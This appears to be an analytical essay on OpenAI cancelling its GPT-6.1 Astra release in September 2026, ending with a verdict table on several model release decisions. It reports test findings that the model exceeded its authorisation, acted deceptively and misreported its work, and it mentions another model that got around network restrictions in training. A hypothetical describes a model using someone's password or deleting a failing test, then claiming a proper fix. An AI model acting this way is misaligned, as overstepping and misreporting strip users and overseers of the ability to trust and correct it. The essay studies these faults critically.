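On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the news. Beaumont called the decision a delay in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, while Rai (2026) wrote in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company had shelved the model. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so in practice it skipped a version.

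In internal tests, OpenAI had found that the model sometimes exceeded its authorisation without checking with the user. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests misreported what it had done. It sometimes relied on outside tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The 20 September incident, in which an agent got around its network restrictions during training, involved a different model.

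GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks. CBS News reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described "a trade off" between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. Suppose a programmer asks a model to make a failing test pass, and the proper repair needs access to a locked system. A persistent model keeps looking for a solution where a lazy one would give up. This is useful, but it can also lead the model to use someone else's password or delete the test. If the model then tells the programmer that it fixed the code properly, the programmer has no reason to check.

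For that reason, the two faults together were worse than either alone. A model that oversteps and hides it can repeat the error many times before anyone notices. If the model reports what it did, a user can correct it, and a misleading report about harmless work may do little damage.

The loss from cancelling was small. OpenAI's customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. According to OpenAI's list of releases, GPT-6.1 Sol came out on 29 September, the day after the cancellation, with "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have added 1% to what AI was worth to American consumers, cancelling it cost them about $35 million a week until something better arrived, and the true figure was probably lower. Customers who wanted a newer model could also use one of the several Gemini 4 models Google released that autumn.

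It was consistent for OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra for going beyond its limits while continuing to sell GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had just criticised for a similar reason. GPT-6.1 Astra was the more deceptive of the two, and a company can sensibly refuse to make its product less honest even if the current version is imperfect. Withdrawing a model also disrupts people who already depend on it, whereas cancelling an upgrade does not.

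So the cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will reject an upgrade that gets worse in an important respect, but much weaker evidence that GPT-6 Astra was safe enough to sell. Jain said OpenAI had an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment, but didn't say what score a model would need. If OpenAI published the results of the same tests for both models, outsiders could see whether GPT-6 Astra had passed comfortably or only just.

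The announcement came at a convenient time for OpenAI. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and its executives were due to meet President Trump that same day alongside those of other AI companies. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to drop GPT-6.1 Sol, since the much cheaper model would have competed with the new Astra. But admitting that a model misleads its users is an unflattering way to drop it. The timing could explain why OpenAI spoke publicly on 28 September, but it gives little reason to doubt that the faults were real.

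OpenAI didn't slow its releases for long. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol came later, according to the Turkish news report *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* from Webtekno. The new Astra costs developers 20% less than GPT-6 Astra and completes difficult tasks with less output. Early testers reported cleaner code and fewer rounds of revision. But a model could improve in cost and quality and still overstep its limits. The best check would be to compare GPT-6 Astra, the cancelled model and GPT-6.2 Astra on the tests that led to the cancellation.

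We can be fairly confident that OpenAI was right to cancel the release, because the faults were serious and the delay did users little harm. The main weakness of this verdict is that nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI. The verdict would change if the tests showed only a trivial difference between the cancelled model and GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra turned out to have the same faults, the September cancellation would still have been right, but releasing GPT-6.2 Astra would have been a mistake.

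### The three verdicts

| Decision | Verdict | Confidence | Fact that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds Mythos-class models back from February to June 2026 | Justified, with a reasonable end date | Moderate, and lower for the period before April | Adequate safeguards were ready by April, and Anthropic was waiting for chips |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra from 3 September 2026 with its advanced hacking functions restricted | Defensible for most uses, probably a few weeks early for unattended work with tools | Low | OpenAI knew of AISI's result before the release and had either fixed the problem or ignored it |
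| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 | Justified | Fairly high | The model was only trivially worse than GPT-6 Astra on honesty and staying within scope |
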